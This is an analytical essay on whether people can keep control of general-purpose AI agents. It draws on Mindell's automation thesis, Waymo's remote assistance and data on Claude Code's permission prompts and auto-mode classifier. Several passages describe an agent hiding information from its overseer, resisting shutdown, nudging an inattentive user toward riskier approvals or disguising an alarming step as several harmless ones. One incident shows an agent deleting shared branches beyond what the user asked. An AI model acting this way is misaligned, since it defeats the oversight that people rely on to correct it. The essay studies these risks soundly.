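# Does the human-in-the-loop thesis hold for general-purpose AI agents?

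## The claim that people stay in control of automated machines

In human-in-the-loop control, a machine does part of a job while a person can approve, correct or stop it. Airline pilots work this way with autopilots, as do operators who watch an undersea robot's cameras from a ship. In his 2015 book *Our Robots, Ourselves*, David Mindell, a historian and engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), argues for the human-in-the-loop thesis, which holds that people stay in control of automated machines once the machines enter real use, and that full autonomy is a myth.

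Mindell based the human-in-the-loop thesis on submersibles, aircraft and spacecraft. Companies have since begun using AI agents in daily work. An agent is a language model that pursues a goal over many steps by using tools such as a command line or a browser. Because agents are software, one company can run thousands of copies at once, and the copies act faster than people can read. If the thesis holds for agents too, there is less reason to fear what AI researchers call loss of control, in which people can no longer direct or stop AI systems. If it does not, the long safe record of submersibles and airliners gives little reassurance about agents.

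### Three myths and four questions

Mindell joined the Deep Submergence Laboratory at Woods Hole, Massachusetts, as a junior engineer right after college, went on more than 30 oceanographic expeditions and flies his own plane. He draws on this experience and the history of spaceflight to argue against three beliefs about automation.

The myth of linear progress is the belief that machines advance from direct human operation, through remote control, to full autonomy. Mindell's example is the political scientist Peter Singer, who wrote in *Wired for War* that policymakers and the technology itself were both pushing people out of the loop. In a talk at Google in October 2015, Mindell replied that there is no evidence the technology does this by itself. He pointed to Woods Hole's family tree of undersea vehicles, which starts with a crewed submarine and passes through remote robots to autonomous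 ones. The vehicles at the top are hybrids that switch between remote and autonomous operation.

The myth of replacement is the belief that machines take over human jobs one for one. More often, automation makes a task more complicated and adds to the workload or moves it to somebody else. Human factors researchers had known this for some time. Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000) observed in *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* that automation "does not merely supplant but changes human activity".

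Mindell rejects the myth of full autonomy, the belief that robots can operate entirely on their own. He argues that a machine independent of all human direction would be useless, and that any apparently autonomous system has a "wrapper of human control" around it that makes it useful.

The claim rests mostly on three examples, one of which is the Apollo program. Apollo's engineers first imagined astronauts as passengers with two buttons, one to go to the moon and one to come home. But the computer that flew had sophisticated software that put the astronauts in command of the landing.

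Engineers also expected submersibles to become fully automatic, until better communications made full automation less useful. In *Robots and us*, a 2015 MIT News article about the book, Mindell said the vehicles are more effective when they have "even a little communication" with the people who monitor and control them.

Airliners can land themselves in certain conditions, but trained pilots still manage the systems, make the critical decisions and often steer. According to Mindell, pilots constantly make small corrections, and they catch mistakes, including those of air traffic controllers.

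He chose such places because people there had to rely on robots for 30 or 40 years, and he takes them as a preview of ordinary life. In 2015 he even forecast that cars would not become fully driverless. He advises asking where a system's people are, who they are, what each of them does and when, instead of asking whether the system is manned or unmanned. For example, nobody is on Mars, but a team in California directs the rovers, does all the geology and copes with a signal delay of about 20 minutes, so "unmanned" is accurate for the vehicles but misleading for the system as a whole.

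The questions also show that the thesis has a weak version, that some person is involved somewhere in the system, and a strong version, that a person can see what the machine does and change it in time. Mindell's statements support both. MIT News reports him as finding a driver or pilot "somewhere in the network" of the most advanced vehicles, which is the weak version. His ideal of a car that does what he wants, and only when he wants it, is the strong one. He also counts programming as a way of placing human intentions in software that runs later. On that count, the weak version holds for every machine ever built, and full autonomy is a myth by definition. People design and bury landmines, which Mindell mentioned at Google as autonomous weapons, but nobody is in control when one goes off. Only the strong version bears on whether people could lose control of AI.

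### Sheridan's scale and the "perfect five"

Engineers have a standard way of stating how much a person controls. Thomas Sheridan, a mechanical engineer at MIT, developed it with William Verplank for the remote operation of undersea vehicles, Mindell's own field. Sheridan and Verplank (1978), in *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, treated automation as a matter of degree, with ten levels. In the wording that Parasuraman and colleagues later gave them, the levels come to this:

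| Level | What the computer does |
|---|---|
| 1 | Nothing; the person decides and acts |
| 2 | Offers a complete set of options |
| 3 | Narrows the options to a few |
| 4 | Suggests one option |
| 5 | Carries out its suggestion if the person approves |
| 6 | Allows the person a limited time to veto, then acts |
| 7 | Acts, then always informs the person |
| 8 | Acts, and informs the person only on request |
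| 9 | Acts, and informs the person only if its own program selects that |
| 10 | Decides and acts alone, and ignores the person |

Up to level 5, the person is in the loop, meaning the machine cannot act until she approves. At level 6 she is on the loop, meaning the machine acts unless she stops it, so her control depends on her watching and having enough time to veto. From level 7 upwards, she learns of each action afterwards, if at all, and what she can still do about it depends on whether the action is reversible.

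Mindell calls his ideal the "perfect five", but he uses the number loosely, since level 5 in the table is a machine that waits for a person's approval. He describes a machine whose operator understands and trusts its automation and can move it up and down the scale to suit the situation. His model is the first moon landing, in which Neil Armstrong moved the computer from a highly automated targeting mode to a less automated one that still held the spacecraft's attitude while he steered. The popular story, that he switched off the computer in the last minute and landed by hand to avoid a crater, is wrong.

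Mindell also insists that five is harder to build than ten. He said that engineers had worked out 20 years earlier how to make an unmanned aircraft take off, fly somewhere and land, but had barely begun to think about how to do this among other aircraft and above people's homes. He had worked on such a case, an autonomous cargo helicopter for the US Navy's research office, meant to land supplies near a marine who was not a pilot and had 15 minutes of training. Marines who heard the idea found it terrifying, so the designers reduced the helicopter's behaviour to a few simple states that the marine could recognise. They also gave him a few commands, which he had about a minute to use: go away, abort, circle, or choose another landing zone.

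That minute also matters when the machine is a program. So does a refinement by Parasuraman and colleagues, who applied the levels separately to gathering information, analysing it, deciding and acting. A system can be at level 5 for acting and near level 10 for gathering information, in which case a person approves every action but bases the approval on information the machine selected.

### What an AI agent does, and what its user does

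A chatbot mainly answers questions, while an agent, as Data & Society's *The Oversight Fallacy* (2026) describes it, turns a user's high-level goal into a plan and carries it out across websites, files and programs. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, an essay from the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University, gives the example of a user who asks for a research report on the use of generative AI in the United States. The agent shows the user a draft plan. It collects websites and scholarly databases, finds which require a login, and asks the user for passwords. It skips articles it cannot open. It then writes research questions, picks a dataset, and tries an analysis tool that needs an access key. If the user has no key, it changes the analysis to do without the tool. Finally, it proposes a format and, once the user confirms it, writes the report.

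In that run the user was what the essay calls an approver, who steps in only to clear an obstacle or sign off on a consequential action. The essay describes five possible roles for the user, and the same agent with the same tools can work with a user in any of them. An operator plans and does the work, while the agent suggests search terms or summarises a page on request. A collaborator edits the agent's plan, keeps some of the tasks and can take over the rest at any time. A consultant gives feedback while the agent plans and executes, and can pause the agent but not take over its work. The fifth role, after the approver, is the observer, who can only read the activity logs and press an emergency off-switch.

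The essay's main claim is that developers choose among these roles. They may require a very capable agent to consult its user before every step, or let a weak one run unattended on an easy job. This is close to Mindell's view that more advanced technology need not mean more automation, and it is the best support for the human-in-the-loop thesis as applied to general-purpose agents.

The fit is loose in three places, though. An approver is in the loop only for the actions that she or the developer marked in advance as needing approval. In the example, the agent chose the sources, dropped the inaccessible articles and picked the dataset without asking, and any of those choices could have spoiled the report. The observer is barely on the loop, since a log helps stop an action only if somebody reads it before the action is complete. The essay also defines a user as whoever issues the request,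 "human or AI", so when one agent gives work to another, the approver may be a program. Answering Mindell's first question, where the people are, then means tracing the requests back to a person.

The essay also gives a reason to leave people out when information is too complex for the user to follow, since her intervention may add errors that the agent would have avoided. Mindell's case for the pilot assumes the reverse, that the person on the spot knows something the designers did not. That was true of Armstrong and the crater, but it is less obviously true of a user who looks at a summary of 200 files she has never opened.

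The definition of an agent can decide in advance whether people stay in control. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025), an assessment of the research on general-purpose AI, defines an agent as a system that plans and acts "with little to no human oversight". Under that definition, the strong version of the claim is false of agents by definition. The Knight Institute essay leaves open how much the user is involved, so it is a better starting point for a test.

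### Two ways to lose control

The same 2025 report defines control as the ability to oversee an AI system and to adjust or halt it when it behaves in unwanted ways. Loss of control is a scenario in which one or more general-purpose systems operate outside anyone's control, "with no clear path to regaining control". The report distinguishes active from passive loss. In active loss, the systems undermine control, for instance by hiding what they do or making themselves hard to shut down. In passive loss, people stop exercising control. They delegate important decisions to systems too opaque, complex or fast for meaningful oversight, or they trust the systems and nobody requires them to check. Competition can push companies and governments to delegate more than they would like.

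The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) keeps the distinction between active and passive loss of control but moves passive loss to a footnote. The footnote describes it as over-reliance on AI for decisions and other important functions of society, and refers the reader to a section on human autonomy. Both editions focus mainly on active loss. The 2026 definition now covers cases in which regaining control is "either extremely costly or impossible", so control can count as lost even when regaining it is possible.

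Other writers define loss of control differently. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025) found no common, clear definition in the AI literature or in other safety-critical industries. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) counts control that is passively ceded as well as control that is actively undermined. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) covers only systems that seek power, on the grounds that it is much harder to recover from a system that resists correction than from one that is merely unpredictable. That is a sound reason to study the active form first, but it does not show that the passive form is rare. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) adds that disruption alone can make people lose control without any AI gaining it.

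Mindell's thesis applies mostly to the passive form, because it concerns what people do with machines that are not working against them. He made this point at Google when an audience member asked about armed robots, saying that a poorly designed robot was far more likely to kill you than an evil one. Submersibles do not hide their position from the ship in order to finish a dive, so experience with vehicles is little evidence about a system that would hide information from its operators to finish a task.

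Passive loss, by contrast, has been documented for decades, and not all of the evidence supports Mindell. The National Research Council's *Supervisory Control Systems* (1983) described a growing class of jobs that gave operators "very high levels of responsibility and very little to do". People in such jobs are prone to automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output even when it is wrong. Studies of aviation and monitoring tasks, summarised in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, found that users overlook problems the automation fails to flag and also act on its bad advice. In a randomised experiment with 2,784 participants who labelled data with AI help, people corrected the AI's errors less often when a correction took extra effort, and also when they thought well of AI. The effort result matters more for agents, since checking a long piece of agent work takes a lot of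 effort. Skills can also fade. Three months after a clinic introduced AI support, its clinicians' ability to find tumours without it had dropped by about 6%.

The two forms can also occur together. Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents raises the possibility that an agent whose aims conflict with its user's could exploit a user who has stopped paying attention and gradually lead her to approve riskier actions.

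### What Mindell has said since, and three objections

Mindell's recent public remarks on AI are about industry. In an episode of Cobot's robotics podcast *Deployed*, online by June 2026, he discusses why the demonstration is never the hard part, why industrial change takes about 30 years, and why the real problem with automation is too few robots. The episode's description extends one theme of the book to AI companies, with the remark that from Thinking Machines to OpenAI there is "no technology story that isn't a human story". Daniel (2026), in *Exploring the societal impacts of AI*, also lists him among the names attached to an MIT forum on AI in democracy, politics and the workplace. None of this concerns the control of AI agents, and he appears to have published nothing on that subject, so others who apply his thesis to agents have to defend that extension themselves.

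Defenders of the thesis must answer three objections. First, a user who faces hundreds of requests starts approving them without examining them, so oversight becomes a formality. Second, competition removes people from the loop, because a company that pays reviewers and waits for them falls behind a rival that does neither. Third, engineers can use the thesis to design good machines, but no one can use it to predict the course of history.

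In *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed*, Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues (2025) argue that the risk to people rises with the control that users cede, and that developers should therefore not build fully autonomous agents. This unintentionally gives some force to the last objection, because the recommendation would be unnecessary if such agents could not exist. A defender of the thesis can correctly reply that somebody would still have written the agent, started it and paid for its computing, but this supports only the weak version of the thesis.

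## What kept people in control of vehicles, and the 2015 forecast about driverless cars

The human-in-the-loop thesis can be read as a law of history, that people will stay in the loop whatever anyone chooses, or as a design recommendation, that engineers should keep people in the loop because machines work better that way. Only the law would assure us that people will stay in the loop with AI agents, since a company can ignore a recommendation. Mindell's words support both readings.

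### A law or a prescription

In a 2015 interview with IEEE Spectrum, an engineering magazine, Mindell called his case "an empirical argument" drawn from 40 years of autonomous systems. He said his book has 30 to 40 examples, and that human judgment and experience temper the machine's autonomy in every one. *Should cars be fully driverless?* (Dizikes, 2015) quotes him as saying that when autonomous systems get into the real world, full autonomy is "not the direction they head". These claims describe what happens regardless of who designs the machine.

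Yet he also told IEEE Spectrum that "there is no natural kind of progress" and that people have to choose the kinds they want. If so, the next company could choose differently, even after 40 years of the same choice. When asked whether the future he hoped for was also the likely one, he said he hoped so.

The two readings are compatible if the law works through failure, meaning that companies may choose full autonomy, but their machines turn out worse, customers stay away, and the design dies out. Mindell came close to saying this when he called full autonomy "a loser of an approach" in other fields. He argued that a fully autonomous machine works only if its engineers completely understood the task and surroundings before the trip, and that people on the spot keep seeing things nobody foresaw. He also said that Soviet spacecraft of the 1960s and 1970s were more automated than NASA's mainly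 because Soviet computers were less advanced, while NASA's digital computers could give astronauts a more finely graded role in the flight. On this account, the thesis predicts which designs will win, and that prediction could be wrong.

### The forecast and its outcome

Mindell told IEEE Spectrum that fully autonomous vehicles would appear in niches such as Disney World, college campuses, military bases and centres for elderly people, where conditions are well controlled and change little. Dizikes reports that Mindell also predicted that Google's fully driverless model would not be the most successful one, partly because people dislike handing over something as basic as driving to "a big, opaque corporation". He gave no date for either prediction. In 2019 he told MIT News that learning to build robust autonomy into safety-critical systems at scale might take most of the century.

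Google's project became Waymo, a company owned by Google's parent Alphabet that runs taxis with nobody at the wheel. Waymo gave about 50,000 paid rides a week in May 2024 and more than 500,000 in 2026, and by December 2026 it was in 15 US markets (UA.News, *Waymo opens robotaxi access to teens in six US cities*, relaying TechCrunch). It opened in Denver, San Diego and Tampa in September (Compton, 2026, *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities*). In October it began adding nearly 250 square miles to five of its service areas (UA.News, *Waymo to expand US robotaxi areas by nearly 250 square miles*). Children of 13 can ride alone in eight cities if a parent links the accounts.

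Mindell's forecast about niches has failed. His niches were places where little changes, which doesn't describe traffic in San Francisco or Los Angeles, even if each Waymo service area is a controlled environment of a sort because the cars stay on roads the company has mapped in advance. He was also wrong about at least part of the public, since a few hundred thousand people a week ride in driverless cars. His prediction about the most successful model is harder to judge, because the roughly 3,000 driverless taxis are far outnumbered by cars that people still drive themselves, many of them with the kind of driver assistance he favoured.

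Mindell asked IEEE Spectrum who had ever demonstrated a fully autonomous car that was safer. Waymo's latest figures, published in September 2026, cover 270 million miles in five metropolitan areas through the end of June. Its cars had 82% fewer injury-causing crashes than human drivers would have had there, and 95% fewer crashes with serious injury or worse. These are the company's own figures, but they have some outside support. eWeek's *Waymo's Safety Stats Are So Good* describes a peer-reviewed study of an earlier 56 million miles, which found 85% fewer suspected serious injuries. Quartz (2026) adds that the insurer Swiss Re collaborated on the research and that Waymo reports its crashes to federal safety authorities.

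Quartz notes that the data cover only pre-mapped urban roads. They also reveal little about deaths alone, because Americans have a little over one road death per 100 million miles driven, so human drivers would have caused only about three in 270 million miles. Waymo compares its cars with ordinary drivers, so the figures do not test Mindell's argument that a good driver with good automation would beat the driverless car. In the same interview, he made the narrower claim that there was no evidence that removing human judgment would make driving safer, and the figures now provide a good deal of it.

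### Whether remote assistants are people in the loop

Waymo's cars get advice from people working remotely. In February 2026 Senator Edward Markey asked seven companies how their remote staff work, and Waymo's reply describes the procedure. When a car meets an ambiguous situation, its software sends a request for advice, sometimes even when it could confidently go ahead. The request goes to an available assistant who has passed a test for that type of request. Requests range from checking whether a passenger has left the car to suggesting a path around an obstacle. The assistant answers within seconds.

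Meanwhile the car keeps driving and making decisions, and in the vast majority of cases it resolves the question before the assistant answers. It can also reject the assistant's advice. The assistants do not monitor cars between requests, and they cannot steer or brake them. The closest thing to remote driving is a tool that lets a specially trained team prompt a stopped car to move off a fast road at 2 miles an hour. As of February 2026, nobody had used it outside training.

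According to Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026), about 70 assistants are on duty at any time for 3,000 vehicles, or about one for every 43 cars. The vehicles provide more than 400,000 rides a week. If the assistants divided their time equally among the rides, each ride would get less than two minutes of one assistant's time.

Other companies give their staff different powers. May Mobility's assistants can approve a manoeuvre that the vehicle proposes outside its pre-approved behaviour, though the vehicle checks their answer. Tesla told Markey that its staff can take over a car and drive it at up to 10 miles an hour. Aurora (2026), which runs driverless trucks, requires its trucks to stay safe if nobody answers a request, for instance by pulling off the freeway.

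A defender of the thesis can reply that these people are the human in the loop, and that "driverless" misdescribes the system just as "unmanned" misdescribes a Mars rover. *Remote Back Seat Operators* (2026), from Markey's office, similarly argues that frequent help from remote staff would undermine the companies' claims about autonomy. All seven companies refused to disclose how often their staff step in, so outsiders can't tell how much the cars depend on them. The staff do have some influence. The National Transportation Safety Board found that a Waymo car illegally passed a school bus with its stop sign out after relying on incorrect information from a remote assistant. Waymo had assured Markey that the car can refuse bad advice, but in this case it did not.

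The reply supports only the weak version of the thesis, which would be just as true of a company with one assistant for three million cars. Nothing that happens on the road could count against that version, so it can't show whether people control the cars.

The strong version of the thesis, that a person can intervene in time, fails for a single Waymo car in traffic. By design, Waymo's assistants look only when a car sends a request, and their answers play no part in avoiding collisions. When an assistant proposes a path, the person suggests and the computer approves, which reverses the roles at level 5 of Sheridan's scale.

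People at Waymo still have a great deal of control over the fleet as a whole. They choose the streets, test each new version of the software before releasing it, and can withdraw the cars. Nobody controls a particular car at a particular second, but over days and weeks the company can see what its cars do and change it. Waymo has not lost control of its cars in the sense that worries AI researchers. Anyone defending the strong version of the thesis therefore needs to say what the person controls and how quickly. It would matter whether an AI company could stop its agents within a minute or only after a week, and whether the agents had done something irreversible by then.

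### How far 30 to 40 examples reach

The evidence for a law is that Mindell found no exception among his 30 to 40 examples. Even a random sample of that size with no exceptions would be compatible, at the 95% confidence level, with exceptions in 7 to 10% of all cases. His sample was not random, and the examples he gives in interviews are spacecraft, undersea vehicles, airliners and drones. Dizikes describes the underlying argument as one from extreme environments.

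Such environments favour a human operator. Scientists send a robot to a shipwreck to find things that nobody foresaw, so it is useful to have an archaeologist who can redirect it. The vehicles are few and expensive, so one more wage hardly changes the cost of a dive. A taxi company, by contrast, makes much the same trip hundreds of thousands of times a week, and the driver's wage is a large part of the fare. Mindell's sample therefore leans towards cases in which a human operator is very useful and adds little to the cost.

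A fair count would also include machines that operators left for good. Lifts in large buildings once had attendants, and several cities now run metro trains without drivers. Few people think of a lift as an autonomous vehicle, perhaps because full automation worked so well that people lost interest in it. Mindell could reasonably put lifts among his niches with controlled conditions, but the rule would then be that people stay in the loop except where designers manage to control or foresee enough. Waymo has moved that boundary a long way since 2015. The thesis therefore fails as a law, at least as a forecast of where people will remain, but it survives as advice and as a mechanism in which people on the spot are valuable when they know something the designers did not.

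### Six conditions for control

If no law keeps people in control, something particular about submersibles and airliners must have done so. The vehicle cases suggest six conditions. Each was met in some cases, and five of the six were unmet in others.

| Condition | A case that met it | A case that did not |
|---|---|---|
| The person sees what matters | Crew on a ship who watch an undersea robot's cameras | The pilots of a Boeing 737 MAX in 2018 |
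| The person has time | A marine with a minute to wave off a cargo helicopter | A remote assistant when a crash is a second away |
| The person has the skill to judge | Airline pilots who correct a controller's mistake | The crew of Air France Flight 447 in 2009 |
| The person can stop the machine | Armstrong, who changed the landing computer's mode | A remote assistant whose advice the car can reject |
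| The person is worth keeping to whoever runs the machine | The pilots of an airliner | The driver of a taxi in Waymo's cities |
| The machine does not work against the person | All the vehicles | None |

The two airline cases are evidence against the belief that a person at the controls is enough. In the 737 MAX, software that relied on a single faulty sensor repeatedly pushed the aircraft's nose down. Boeing had left that software out of the pilots' manual, so the crew of the first aircraft to crash did not know it existed. A second aircraft crashed five months later. On Flight 447, ice blocked the speed sensors over the Atlantic, the autopilot disconnected, and the crew put a flyable aircraft into a stall and kept it there until it hit the sea. In both cases, the pilots were trained and their own lives were at stake. Mindell told MIT News in 2019 that the 737 MAX was proof that control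 systems are hard to get right even in aviation, with its regulation, training and century-old safety culture.

How long a person can take to respond depends on how quickly harm could occur. The signal delay to Mars does not stop people from directing a rover, because the rover can sit still until the next command. On a freeway, even a two-second delay may be too long.

Whether a company keeps a human operator depends partly on how many customers share the cost. An airline divides two pilots' pay among a hundred or more passengers, while a taxi company divides one driver's pay among one or two. Waymo wrote in its letter that better software has materially reduced the requests per mile and that it expects to adjust its staffing accordingly. Mindell's example of a customer who wants to stay in control was the BMW buyer, who likes driving. That is a good reason for BMW to keep the steering wheel,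 but it doesn't apply to taxi passengers, who don't drive.

Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, reached a similar list from psychology, law, philosophy and computer science. They take the purpose of oversight to be reducing risk, and they propose four conditions that are jointly necessary and sufficient for a person to do this effectively. The overseer must have causal power, meaning she can make a real difference to the system or its effects. She must have epistemic access, meaning she knows enough about the situation to recognise a risk and the action that would reduce it. She must have the self-control to decide on an action and carry it through. She must also have fitting intentions, meaning she wants to reduce the risk. They treat effectiveness as a matter of degree, and they argue that an effective overseer is a morally responsible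 one with fitting intentions.

Causal power corresponds to being able to stop the machine. Sterz and colleagues warn about "pseudo-options" that only seem to let a person intervene, such as a stop button that does not work. Epistemic access covers seeing what matters and much of the skill to judge it. They leave competence out of the definition because it works through the other conditions, and they say time pressure weakens causal power and epistemic access. This is neat in theory, but in practice time and skill should be listed separately because organisations provide them in different ways. Training would have helped the crew of Flight 447, but no amount of training would help a remote assistant prevent a collision.

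The table has no line for self-control or fitting intentions. Sterz and colleagues illustrate self-control with a person who oversees a fleet of autonomous vehicles, a job so dull that her mind inevitably wanders. The six conditions cover her only if "sees" means that she takes in the information, as it should, and not just that a screen displays it. The six conditions also assume that the overseer wants to prevent harm, which is a safe assumption about a pilot but less so about a reviewer paid by the number of cases closed. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025) builds on the same four conditions and draws on workshops and research on work design to advise interface designers on making the overseer's job motivating, since designers can do little else about her intentions.

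Two of the six conditions have no counterpart in the paper by Sterz and colleagues. Their definition assesses an overseer who already has the job, so it does not cover whether anyone will keep paying her, and it does not mention a machine that works against her. Epistemic access does not make the sixth condition redundant, because a machine that hides information is harder to check than a broken sensor. A broken sensor behaves the same way whether or not anyone is inspecting it, so an engineer can find the fault, fix it and trust the repair. If a machine's behaviour depends on who is watching, passing an inspection is weak evidence about what it does afterwards.

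### What changes when the machine is an agent

Waymo has to buy and equip every car it adds, while a company can start a thousand copies of an agent in minutes and pay only for the computing. At Waymo's ratio, a thousand agents would need 23 people on duty, but that ratio works because the cars seldom need a person's answer. If every agent asked for approval every few minutes, 23 people could not examine the requests. Copies of one model will also tend to repeat the same mistake wherever the same situation comes up. Mindell told IEEE Spectrum that at the scale of car use, even minute flaws turn into thousands of deaths. However, an overseer who finds a fault in one copy knows to expect it in the others, and the developer can correct them all together.

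Agents also write faster than people can read, about ten times faster at an ordinary speed of 40 words a second. But most agents can wait for a person to catch up. A car in traffic has to do something at every moment, whereas a program can usually pause for an hour before deleting a database without harming anyone. An agent has to outpace its overseer only when an opponent or a market sets the pace, as in missile defence and automated trading. In other work the company decides how long the agent waits, so whether a person has time to check it depends mostly on whether the company thinks the check is worth the cost of the delay.

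The range of tasks creates a problem that is hard to solve with money. Waymo knows what types of request its assistants will get, so it can test them on each one. A general-purpose agent may write a contract in the morning and analyse laboratory data in the afternoon, and few people can judge both. Mindell's argument from foresight applies fully here, because nobody who builds such an agent can understand all its tasks and surroundings in advance. People therefore have more reason to stay involved with agents than with driverless taxis, but the person involved is less likely to have the skill to judge the work.

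A pilot goes down with the aircraft, so she has a strong reason to pay attention. Personal danger cannot fully explain human control, though, because the crew of a research ship and the rover team in California risk only their vehicle and their work. But they will almost certainly notice if the vehicle is lost, and a road crash brings police and investigators. When an agent puts a wrong figure in a spreadsheet, the person who approved it may never learn of the mistake, which may harm a stranger instead. Sterz and colleagues list accountability among the things that can keep an overseer attentive, but it is difficult to hold anyone accountable for an error that nobody has found.

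Aviation licenses its crews and certifies its aircraft. Driverless taxis have fewer safeguards, though Waymo's remote assistants must hold a driving licence, the company reports crashes to federal authorities, and an outside firm audited its remote assistance in 2025. No authority has to certify a general-purpose agent before its developer releases it, and the person who oversees one needs no licence. The record of airliners depends on both pilots and the institutions around them, so it would be a mistake to expect the same result from an office worker with an approval button.

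The last difference is that an agent can work against its overseer. Waymo's cars also overrule people, but only for safety, as their engineers intended, and the company logs every exchange. An agent pursues a goal that somebody gave it, and an overseer can keep it from reaching that goal by refusing permission. The agent usually also writes the request and the summary that the overseer uses to decide. An altimeter shows the same height whether or not the pilot is about to approve a descent, but an agent's account of its own work could leave out the detail that would make the overseer refuse, or divide one alarming step into several that look harmless.

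## Permission prompts in a coding agent: what human approval catches

Software developers were the first to supervise agents in large numbers, so the best evidence on what human approval catches comes from coding agents. Much of it concerns Claude Code, from the AI company Anthropic. A developer describes a task in ordinary language, and Claude, Anthropic's language model, reads and edits the project's files and runs commands on the developer's computer.

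Until August 2026, Claude Code by default stopped before each command or file change and showed a permission prompt, a request for the user to allow one action. The user could approve, refuse, or tell the agent not to ask again about that kind of command. This arrangement is level 5 on Sheridan's scale. It meets two of the six conditions for control better than most vehicles do. The user has time, because the agent waits as long as she likes, and she can stop the machine, because the command does not run if she refuses. For these reasons, human approval ought to work here if it works for any agent.

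### What users do with the prompts

According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users approve 97% of permission prompts. An earlier Anthropic engineering post, *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, put the figure at 93%. The company attributes the high approval rate to approval fatigue, in which people pay less attention after many requests for approval. A developer may have to answer dozens or hundreds of prompts a day, often in the middle of other work.

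Users describe much the same thing. Salerno, Gao and colleagues (*Let the Agent Do It?*, 2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115 more. One interviewee complained that "every 10 seconds I have to click something", which defeated the point of being faster. Another, with three hours to deliver some work, had the agent generate it and read none of it. In the survey, 47.7% said they read permission requests carefully, 20.6% approved by default, and 33.6% had become less careful over time. People tend to overstate how careful they are, so the true figures are probably worse.

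Many users had found ways to avoid the prompts. Anthropic reports that by June 2026, 49.5% of active users of the command-line version had written a standing rule that lets some commands run without a prompt. About 5% of users allowed any command, and another 43% allowed any program in a language such as Python, which has the same effect because an agent can write a Python program to do almost anything. A quarter of interactive sessions started in a mode that skips the permission checks.

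Human approval misses some harmful actions partly because the prompts tell users too little. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026), a survey of permission designs, notes that most prompts in commercial products show only the raw command on a single line, the least informative format. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examines 290 reports of agents damaging files, and the user's review was a factor in 105 of them. In 80 reports, the user had switched on automatic approval. In 31, some of which overlap with the 80, the prompt showed a command but not its effect on the files. For example, "python3 setup.py" looks routine, but a user who approves it authorises whatever code the script contains, which the prompt doesn't show.

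The marine in Mindell's cargo helicopter project had only a few commands to choose from, while Claude Code's users had to make many small decisions, each hard to interpret.

### Rejections show engagement, not detection

Claude Code can also present a plan for approval before it starts work, and users reject 39% of those plans, compared with 3% of individual permission requests. People evidently read the plans, which are in ordinary language, concern what the developer wants, and arrive when it is still easy to change course.

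Neither rate measures how many dangerous actions people catch, though. Suppose an agent makes 1,000 requests, of which 10 are dangerous. A developer who refuses exactly those 10 has reviewed perfectly, with an approval rate of 99%. Another who refuses 30 at random has an approval rate of 97% and about a three in four chance of catching none of the 10. Since most requests in coding are harmless, a careful reviewer should approve nearly all of them. The 97% is a reason to suspect careless review, but it doesn't prove it.

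The 39% needs the same caution, because people reject plans for many reasons, most of them unrelated to danger. In *From Delegation to Action Approval*, Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) asked 203 developers why they step in while an agent works. Developers said the agent had misunderstood the task (65%), chosen a wrong or overcomplicated approach (54%), or changed more than they requested (51%). Only 34% mentioned a risky or destructive command. So a developer might reject two plans in five because she wants a simpler design, and still approve a plan that includes a step that wipes a database.

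Measuring detection requires knowing which requests are dangerous and counting how many of them people refuse. Anthropic has done this for single commands, but nobody appears to have done it for plans, where human review looks most promising.

### An automated check in place of the person

Anthropic replaced the prompts with auto mode, in which a second program decides whether an action may run. Auto mode became the default for new sessions on the Pro, Max and Team plans on August 14, 2026 (Hall, 2026, *PSA*). Enterprise and API customers kept the old default for the time being. On October 22, Anthropic said auto mode would become the default in most Claude apps on the same three plans the following week.

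Auto mode sorts actions by risk. File reads and searches need no check. Edits inside the project folder also need no check, because the developer can review and reverse them later. Auto mode still applies a user's narrow standing rules but sets aside very broad ones. A language model acting as a classifier decides whether to allow or block each remaining action, including most terminal commands, web requests and changes outside the project.

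The classifier works in two stages. The first gives only a yes or no, with instructions to block if in doubt. In a test on 10,000 real actions by Anthropic's staff, this stage blocked 8.5% of harmless actions. To reduce these wrongful blocks, the classifier checks whatever it flagged a second time, reasoning before it decides. This lowered the rate of wrongful blocks to 0.4%, but it also let a few more dangerous actions through.

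More than 20 default rules cover actions such as mass deletion, sending internal data outside the company, disabling logs and skipping the review of shared code. The classifier also has to assess whether the user authorised the action. In one case from Anthropic's incident log, a user asked for help to "clean up old branches" (parallel versions of the code), and the agent started deleting branches on the shared server. Auto mode would block this because the user may have meant only the branches on her own machine.

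The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's actions, but Anthropic removes everything the agent writes about them. Otherwise, that text might lead the classifier to a bad decision, for instance if the agent claimed that the user had already agreed. This partly meets the sixth condition, that the machine does not work against its overseer.

When the classifier blocks an action, the agent looks for a safer way or asks the user. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking for approval. Otherwise the user is on the loop, supervising only what she happens to notice. Anthropic employees write the default rules and can change them for everyone, much as Waymo's engineers control the fleet but not any particular car.

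### The experiment with 1,053 testers

To compare the classifier with human reviewers, Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor. The testers did coding work in an environment built for the study and knew they were being evaluated, but not on which behaviour. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Only the text of the prompt changed, so approval did no damage.

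The testers refused 143 of the dangerous commands, or 13.6%. The classifier blocked 937 of the same 1,053, or 89%. It blocked 800 that the testers had approved, and the testers refused 6 that it allowed. The rest of the table follows by subtraction:

| | Tester refused | Tester approved | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier blocked | 137 | 800 | 937 |
| Classifier allowed | 6 | 110 | 116 |
| Total | 143 | 910 | 1,053 |

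If either the tester or the classifier could stop a command, together they would stop 943, or 89.6%. That is 76 percentage points more than the tester stops alone, and about half a point more than the classifier stops alone (89.0%).

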